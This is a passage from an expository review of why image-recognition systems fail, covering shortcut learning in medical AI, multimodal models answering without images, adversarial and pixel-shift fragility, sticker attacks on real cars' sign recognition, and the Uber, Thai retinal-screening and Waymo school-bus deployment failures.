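Ink on the skin had a similar effect on a melanoma detector that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the detector on photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each taken with and without purple surgical ink beside the lesion. The ink reduced the detector's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, from 84.1 to 45.8 percent, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Cropping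 the images to the mole reduced that number to 3. Because the moles were the same each time, the ink must have caused the extra alarms. The study suggests that the detector learned to respond to ink because most of the marked lesions in its training images were melanomas, though this is less certain. The detector had also learned about the disease itself, since it found 22 of the 23 melanomas when no ink was present.

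Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this practice with 408 images from publications and websites and 112,120 from the NIH. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. In one test, moving a left/right marker from a positive image to a negative one multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

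DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler networks lost just as much performance, and so did networks tested only on patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show evidence of COVID-19. Training on the Valencia images, where both groups came from the same region, did not solve the problem either. Other COVID-19 models learned to tell children from adults, or patients lying down from patients standing up, according to *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*.

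Testing at another hospital will not reveal a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that shoulder position differed between infected and uninfected patients in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that models kept at new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

These studies used networks from 2020 or earlier. Developers in pathology now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on tissue images, usually without diagnostic labels. It converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers summarising it, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings. Pretraining without diagnostic labels does not reward the network for using the hospital to predict the diagnosis. But hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and the embeddings reflect these differences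 as well as the biology.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) built on an earlier finding that the embeddings of one set of models clustered by medical centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that current models' embeddings still predict the centre with high accuracy. It compared 20 models and ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, so some models are consistently less sensitive to differences between centres than others. Another measure is the robustness index used in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), which is high if images with similar embeddings tend to share a tissue or cancer type and low if they tend to share a medical centre. The benchmark covers 34 centres.

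An embedding that reveals the hospital can cause errors in a classifier built on it, but only if the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis in that classifier's own training data. This happens when, for example, one centre supplied most of the examples of a particular cancer. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the balanced network performed about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, although the images still revealed where they came from. A developer who uses someone else's foundation model therefore needs to check for links between hospital and diagnosis in the training data for each new task.

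### Answering without the image

Multimodal models accept text along with images, and they can use the wording of a question as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on medical questions with and without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9 percent with the images and 67.6 percent without them. The score without images could be legitimate, because many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7 percent of these right without it, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Its score fell to 20 percent when the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, so it had been using clues in the original options.

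In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. They also trained a small language model on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10 percent on average, without receiving any X-rays. For a fairer test, the team removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score on microscopy questions fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. The lower score is probably too low, because the filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck.

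Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training can let a model ignore the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest possible cross-entropy is H(A | Q, V) for a model that uses the image and H(A | Q) for one that ignores it, where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question almost determines the answer, this difference is close to zero, so training barely favours the model that uses the image.

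Good scores without images show that a benchmark is flawed, but a model may still use the image when it has one. To test this, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. When only one of the two patients had the finding in question, a correct answer should change. Three of the five multimodal models changed about half of their correct answers in these cases, but only about a quarter when both patients had the finding or both lacked it, so they were using the image, though unreliably. A fourth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to everything. The fifth, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0 percent of its correct answers when the patients differed on the finding and 13.6 percent when they did not, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding.

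A model that received only the text of the questions scored higher overall than these last two. In one part of the test, where every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8 percent, mostly by answering yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73.

Models also differ in what they do when an image is missing. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that an image was attached, sent none and asked for a diagnosis. When the user claimed to be a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. It declined every time when the user gave no personal details or wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". GPT-5.4 gave some diagnoses for every demographic group tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. A hospital that tested Claude only with the "skin lesion"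 wording would have concluded that it handled missing images safely.

### When context is useful

Cues outside an object can be legitimate evidence of what it is. Cars are usually on roads, so a road beneath a distant blur makes it more likely that the blur is a car. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern can be predictive and still mislead anyone who does not understand where it comes from. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes. This could fool a naive listener, but forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure how fast weather systems move.

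Surgical ink predicts melanoma only because doctors mark the moles they already suspect, so the connection depends on a clinic's habits. By contrast, Zech and colleagues note that a detector relying on a cue such as a chest drain might work well at new hospitals, since the cue reflects common medical practice, but it would still fail patients who have not yet been treated. Whether a cue is acceptable therefore depends on the task as well as on how widely the connection holds.

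The same is true of written reports. In *Modalens* (2026), replacing the X-ray with one from another examination, usually of the same patient, changed 20.9 percent of a medical model's answers. When the model also had the radiologist's report, the swap changed only 4.3 percent. Relying on the report is sensible for answering questions about the patient, but it defeats the purpose if the hospital wants the model to catch the radiologist's mistakes.

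Using context concentrates a network's errors in unusual scenes, even when the context is legitimate evidence. Suppose the pixels of a blurred shape favour a person over a shadow by 50 to 1. On a sidewalk, where people and shadows of that shape are equally common, the probability that it is a person is 98 percent. On a highway, where such shadows are a thousand times as common as people, it is 5 percent. Both figures are correct, and a network that uses them will make fewer errors overall. But if it reports only the likelier answer, it will miss people on highways, where a collision is most likely to be fatal. The system should keep using context, but treat a 5 percent chance of a person ahead as a reason to slow down.

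### Remedies for known shortcuts

Collecting data from more hospitals can add a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues pooled data from two sources, the hospital became a cue that neither source had contained on its own. The extra data may still have helped, since the pooled network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one source, but Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the difference could be chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because the additional data has the same biases.

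Balancing the data works better for a cue that developers have identified. When prevalence was equal at the two sources, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared, and the network trained on that data performed best of the five in Indiana. But it scored lowest of the five on the familiar hospitals, so a developer who judged the networks by that score would have rejected it.

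Developers can also keep the data as it is and change what training optimises. Training for worst-group accuracy sorts the images into groups by label and cue, then minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss of network f in group g. In the worked example, there are 4,750 sick patients with the mark, 250 sick patients without it, 250 healthy patients with it and 4,750 healthy patients without it. The rule based on the mark is right for everyone in the two large groups and wrong for everyone in the two small ones, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The rule based on the sign scores 90 percent in every group. Ordinary training prefers the first rule, and worst-group training prefers the second at a cost of five points of average accuracy.

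This requires a record of the cue for every image, or at least for enough images to estimate the loss in each group. The result depends most on the small groups, where images are scarcest. The method also becomes impractical as the number of cues grows. Ten cues, each present or absent, combined with two labels, define 2,048 groups, most of which would be nearly empty.

Another approach is to train the network to discard whatever reveals the source of an image. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when all the infected patients come from one source and all the others from another, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the disease. In pathology, researchers can avoid this by imaging the same tissue with different stains and scanners, so that only the unwanted features differ. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias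 improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends such matched images for improving foundation models after pretraining.

Ahmed and colleagues gave multimodal models extra training examples in which the image was blank or wrong and the correct response was to decline to answer. Across 15 trained models, the rate of unsupported answers to such inputs fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Training the models to refuse more in general did not have this effect. The added examples also made models decline some valid images. Four copies of one model that differed only in their random seed declined between 3.5 and 25 percent of them.

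All of these repairs act on something that a person has already named, such as a hospital, a scanner or a missing image. Automated searches can have the same limit. Each detector in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks whether one property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates infected from uninfected patients. The detectors found both shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 dataset and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but any of these datasets could still contain other shortcuts for which nobody built a detector.

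Zech and colleagues found one such property by accident. Their network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. That difference was obvious once someone looked, but Geirhos and colleagues describe other cues that looking through images would not reveal, because they are fine patterns almost invisible to the human eye.

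## Why can a small change in the input change the answer?

A network that relies on fine patterns in an image can change its answer when those patterns change, even if the image looks the same to a person. This undermines a basic assumption of assurance, that a system which works correctly on its training examples will also work on all similar ones. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this assumption as a hope. People judge similarity by what they can see, but a network receives an image as a list of numbers, and two images that look identical can differ in every number.

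Small changes to an input can be deliberate or unintended. An attacker may alter an input to make the model fail, which produces an adversarial example. Images also change when the camera moves slightly, the light changes or an unexpected object appears. The software between the camera and the network may also process images differently in the finished product than it did in training. The worst case matters for deliberate changes because an attacker searches for the most damaging one available. Camera movement and software differences are not chosen to cause errors, but they affect far more images.

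### The worst change and the typical change

Suppose a simple classifier computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so there are 150,528 inputs xᵢ. Every weight wᵢ is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "pedestrian". Each input then changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

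A movement of 5.9 in the log-odds can take a two-class classifier from 95 percent confidence in one answer to 95 percent confidence in the other. A movement of 0.015 changes a confidence of 95 percent by less than a tenth of a point. Both movements result from changing each input by the same tiny amount. The ratio between them is the square root of the number of inputs. That ratio is 388 here, but it would be only 28 for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels.

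Random testing will therefore almost never find the harmful direction. The chance that a random-sign change raises the score by even 0.1, about a sixtieth of the worst-case increase, is roughly one in 40 billion. A developer could add random noise to a million images, find no errors and still know almost nothing about the worst case. But an attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate the harmful direction. Ruling out every harmful change would take a mathematical guarantee, because no sample of tests can cover every possible change.

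A neural network often behaves approximately like a simple sum when the input changes only slightly, so the arithmetic shows how a small change can alter the answer. It does not explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since the direction of a harmful change depends on the weights, which differ between the two networks.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns from the data. Let f(x) be a number that a network computes from an image x, and let the label y be 1 or −1. The feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is greater than zero. It is non-robust if a small change δ to the image can destroy that agreement, so that the average of the worst case, E[min over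 δ of y·f(x + δ)], is zero or less. Ordinary training rewards such features, as it rewards shortcuts, because they predict the label.

To test this, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a random class for each training image, altered the image almost invisibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. The altered images looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on them still classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would have scored 10 percent, and a network trained on the original images scored 95.3 percent.

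The altered images might have contained some visible evidence for their new labels, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which every class received one fixed wrong label. All dogs, for example, were relabeled as cats. The network trained on these images learned to link anything visible in them with the wrong label, but it still scored 43.7 percent on the ordinary test. The researcher Eric Wallace objected that the alterations came from a network trained on correct labels, and that what it had learned could have passed to the new network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information.

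Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built adversarial examples that do not use these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Comparing a network with a second one might therefore expose an error caused by a bug, but the second network would be more likely to repeat an error caused by a fragile pattern in the data.

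Buckner proposes that some fragile patterns are predictive but misleading artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the network's processing and the world. In the Gibbs phenomenon, for example, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden step overshoots beside the step, however many waves it contains. The overshoot reliably marks where the step is but gives the wrong height. A good test score cannot show whether a pattern is an artefact, so Buckner wants researchers to find out where these patterns come from before deciding whether to use them.

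### Moving an image by one pixel

A slight turn of the camera shifts the whole image. Engineers had reason to expect convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, to tolerate this, because they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position. When an object moves, the detectors' responses should move with it, and their total should stay the same.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested whether networks change their answers when a photograph moves by a single pixel, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When a crop of the photograph filled the frame, common networks changed their answer on roughly 5 to 14 percent of the images. When the photograph was shrunk and placed on a black background, some networks changed their answer on close to 30 percent. The researchers applied the same kind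 of shift to every image rather than searching for a harmful one.

Moving an object slightly can change the answer because most networks keep only some of their detectors' responses, to save computation. Suppose a detector responds with 1 when a headlight is exactly at its centre and 0 otherwise, and the network keeps only the responses at even positions. A headlight at position 6 produces a total of 1. If it moves to position 7, the total is 0, and the headlight no longer affects the network's calculation. A broader detector that responds with ½, 1 and ½ at three neighbouring positions avoids this. The network then keeps the 1 when the headlight is at position 6 and the two halves when it is at position 7, so the total is 1 in both cases.

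Engineers call this kind of distortion aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency, and sharply tuned detectors violate that condition. The problem grows with depth because networks discard responses repeatedly. One network that Azulay and Weiss examined ends up keeping only one response in 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows the same effect as a regular pattern in accuracy, which peaks when the shift matches the network's sampling step and dips in between.

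Developers usually train on randomly shifted crops, but Azulay and Weiss found that this makes a network tolerate shifts only in images very similar to those in the training set. That would explain why the shrunken photographs caused more trouble. The other remedy is to redesign the network so that it smooths its responses before discarding any. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists several such designs, and *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the idea to vision transformers, a newer type of network. In its smallest model, the share of answers that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 83.7 to 99.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy.

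That test used cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. When a real camera moves, it loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For about 40 percent of the images, some one-pixel shift changed the internal representation in leading networks enough that a different photograph became the closest match in a set of 1,300. Labels changed much less often. For DINOv2, the most accurate network in the study, some one-pixel shift changed the label of 6.6 percent of the images. The 40 percent figure matters mainly to developers who build other systems on these representations.

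Later studies tested models that answer questions about images. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B. The table compares their results with those of Shifman and Weiss. The tasks and the sizes of the shifts differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

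| Model | Shift | Shifts that changed the answer (percent) | Images with at least one changed answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | one pixel, realistic | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| DINOv2 | one pixel, realistic | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | up to 16 pixels, cyclic | 8 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | up to 16 pixels, cyclic | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | several cyclic shifts | 6.2 | 16.8 |

Average accuracy can hide this instability almost completely. In the test by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so the two nearly cancelled out. Larger models were more accurate but no less sensitive. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stayed the same under every alteration were much more likely to be correct, so sensitivity can also help indicate whether an answer is right.

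Shifman and Weiss propose a fix that needs no retraining. Their program scores every possible crop of an image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the label of 6.6 percent of images without this method and 1.2 percent with it, though the method lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It doesn't address other natural changes, such as lighting, which *PARC* (2025) found to be among the most disruptive for models that combine images and text.

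### An unexpected object

Adding an object to a scene can change what a detector reports elsewhere in the image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them at many positions in other photographs. The detector often missed an elephant pasted into a picture of a living room. In some positions, the elephant made the detector miss a cup or a book, or label a chair as a couch.

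The researchers then measured the effect on 29 images. They counted a position as harmful if the detector's new output no longer matched its original boxes and classes well, with a match requiring at least 50 percent overlap. They found that 20.6 percent of positions were harmful. Many of these pasted objects covered part of something else, which would make detection harder for a person too. Among positions where the new object covered none of the original detections, the figure fell to 4.5 percent, which is the better estimate of the effect at a distance.

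This happens partly because a detector's features for an object also depend on the pixels around it. In one image, a detector classified a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not correct the error, but blanking out the background inside the box too did. Filling the area outside the box with random noise changed the answer to "dog". Detectors also delete overlapping boxes, so when one box disappears, another can reappear and cause further changes.

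Pasted objects have unnatural edges, which may exaggerate the effect of a small change. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) avoided this by removing seals from aerial images and filling the gaps with realistic ice. In some images, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another. But in 36 of 44 cases the removal left no detections, so the detector was mostly responding to the seals themselves.

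### Different software in training and use

Before a camera image reaches the network, software decompresses the file, resizes the picture and converts its colours. Each step has several accepted methods that give slightly different pixel values. The product may also run the network on a different chip, with less precise numbers or another rounding rule. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, found that decoding and resizing differences alone could shift the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 1 to 5 percent.

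*SysNoise* (2023) measured a wider range of such differences on more than 20 networks, keeping each network's weights fixed and changing only the surrounding software or how the network was run. The detection scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds, how accurately it places the boxes and how many false alarms it gives.

| Difference between training and use | ResNet-50 classifier: loss in accuracy (points) | Faster R-CNN detector: loss in average precision (points) |
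|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing method, worst | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Rounding of layer sizes | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Enlarging of internal feature maps | not applicable | 1.66 |
| Calculation of box edges | not applicable | 2.39 |
| All differences combined | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The classifier started at 76.4 percent and the detector at 37.4, so the combined differences lowered the detector's score by more than a quarter. One of these differences was only whether to add 1 when calculating a box. The decoder affected the classifier's score but hardly changed the detector's, so a developer cannot infer the effect on one task from the effect on another.

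Training against adversarial examples did not reliably protect the networks from these differences, and sometimes made them more sensitive. Training with a random mixture of decoders worked better, reducing the standard deviation in accuracy between decoders from about 0.65 points to 0.07 with no loss of average accuracy. Developers also control the software, unlike the weather or attackers. The simplest precaution is to run the final tests on the same hardware and software as the product, since a score from the training computer measures a slightly different system.

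### Right once and right every time

The strongest current models still fail some simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people generally find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants that change the names, wording or visual layout but keep the same kind of task.

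Every model answered each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the probability that four answers drawn from them are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One wrong answer in six reduces a question's score to a third. A group's score is the product of its four questions' scores. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure.

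Repetition made almost no difference for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try and answered 97.5 percent of questions correctly on all four tries. It mostly failed on particular questions, and its score for whole groups was 92.4 percent. A small change to a question might expose an error that repeating the question rarely would. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant and 11 on the other three questions combined.

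Across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another AI model classified the errors, and a second one put the share at 72 percent. A model that has miscounted objects cannot easily correct the count by reasoning for longer. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its group score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision tasks.

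These percentages do not estimate error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that had already caused at least one failure in a group of earlier models. The exam also does not show that people are more reliable overall. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, less than the best models, and nobody tested the volunteers on the variants. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, which was the models' weakest area, so a human reviewer's sense of which images are easy is a poor guide to where a model needs testing.

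Different models also fail on different images. *HumanVQA* (2026) identified 518 visual questions that at least 85 percent of participants answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved the same 261 of these questions, and only two questions were missed by nine or more models.

### From the laboratory to the road

Most experiments on adversarial examples test a network by itself, and sceptics doubt that the results carry over to complete products. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks can make a detector miss more than 70 percent of its targets and still not affect the full driving system. Tracking, planning and control can all compensate for errors.

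In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in a simulator by placing printed patterns in the scene. Some patterns misled the network without misdirecting the car, because other software overruled the network. Two of the programs, for example, ignore a predicted path that points too far from the next GPS target and steer towards the target instead. Patterns designed to stop the car often worked on several programs, but patterns designed to steer it out of its lane needed more adaptation to each one. GPS data can be used to correct a wrong turn, but not to check whether there is really an obstacle ahead.

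The best evidence from real products comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put stickers on stop signs and speed limit signs, using three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, and drove four recent car models past them. Without access to the cars' software, they designed the stickers on publicly available networks. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, the stickers had no effect in any of three runs. In the other two, they hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original studies transferred their attacks between academic networks.

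Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four models detected a sign that was visible for only one second and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until the car passed the place where it had stood. A sticker must therefore hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If it has a 90 percent chance of doing so at each of ten independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, because a single false detection is enough. If the chance of one is 10 percent at each of the ten moments, the chance of at least one is about 65 percent.

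But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every sticker, and the car that failed had it. The tests covered only sunny afternoons and a speed of 5 miles per hour, and an attacker who had obtained a car's own network might have more success.

Memory and tracking offer little protection against errors that persist from frame to frame, as in the lane-keeping study. A difference in resizing or rounding can cause such errors because it affects every frame in the same way.

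Laboratory success was also a poor guide to which attacks would work on the cars. The method with the highest reported transfer rate between academic networks, 89.8 percent, failed against all four models. One of the two successful stickers came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9 percent.

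## What have failures in deployed systems revealed?

Stickers that fooled neural networks in the laboratory mostly failed to fool real cars, partly because other software in the cars compensated. But accident investigations and recall documents describe failures in which the software, rules and people around a perception model made a modest error deadly, and some in which perception worked.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

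On the night of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in a 2019 report.

In the 18 months before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the company's test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so the crash record provided little evidence of how the system would respond to a person in the road.

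Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. The system then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and driving along the next lane |
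| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Uber's software never predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to estimate her speed and direction, so it treated her as stationary again. When a classification lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would move as that type of object usually does. For a vehicle or bicycle, that meant following the lane. Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have helped either, because Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

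At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about five metres between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. Even without identifying her, the system could have drawn a straight line through her positions over that time and predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. When the delay ended, it was too late to stop, and in that situation the design allowed only an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

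The operator had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip, and the NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The unstable classification was a perception error, but choices about tracking, prediction, braking and staffing made it fatal. Engineers and managers could have reviewed those choices without examining the network's weights.

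### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had excellent test results in Thailand before clinics there began to use it. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) ran it on 25,326 retinal photographs from the national screening programme. It found 97 percent of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74 percent for the programme's human graders. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

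*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations from 11 clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes. Pupils widen in the dark, letting in enough light for a clear picture, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. The system checked image quality before grading, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21 percent).

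Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but the patients concerned then had to see a specialist, often in another place on another day. Some nurses discouraged people from taking part because of the hardship this could cause. Rejections also reduce the share of all cases that the system finds by itself. If disease is equally common among rejected and accepted images, a system that accepts 79 percent of images and finds 97 percent of the cases in them finds about 76 percent of all cases. Cases among the rejected images are found only if those patients see a specialist.

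Ordinary room lighting triggered the problem, and the quality check worked as designed. Google could have discovered the problem earlier by taking photographs in a few typical clinics and counting how many passed the check. Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked rather than diagnostic accuracy, so it remains unknown how often the model would have been wrong on the images the check rejected.

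### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had far more experience than Uber. Its system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation with this document that October, prompted by a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel had stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then driven around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm.

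Waymo explained the cause when it recalled the software in December, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The filing mentions no failure to detect buses or their lights.

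The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event Waymo traced to it happened on 22 September. The 100 million miles were therefore evidence about earlier software. Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, but no collisions.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the filing. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations that month. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. A letter from the district listed 19 violations in all, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo from NHTSA official Topka (2025). By late January the count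 was 23 (Education Week, 2026). That is a slower pace than in the autumn, though the numbers are small and the winter holidays fell in between.

One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one in the filing. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was meant to catch errors, mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The account does not establish whether the car sent the query because its perception was uncertain or because its rules required confirmation.

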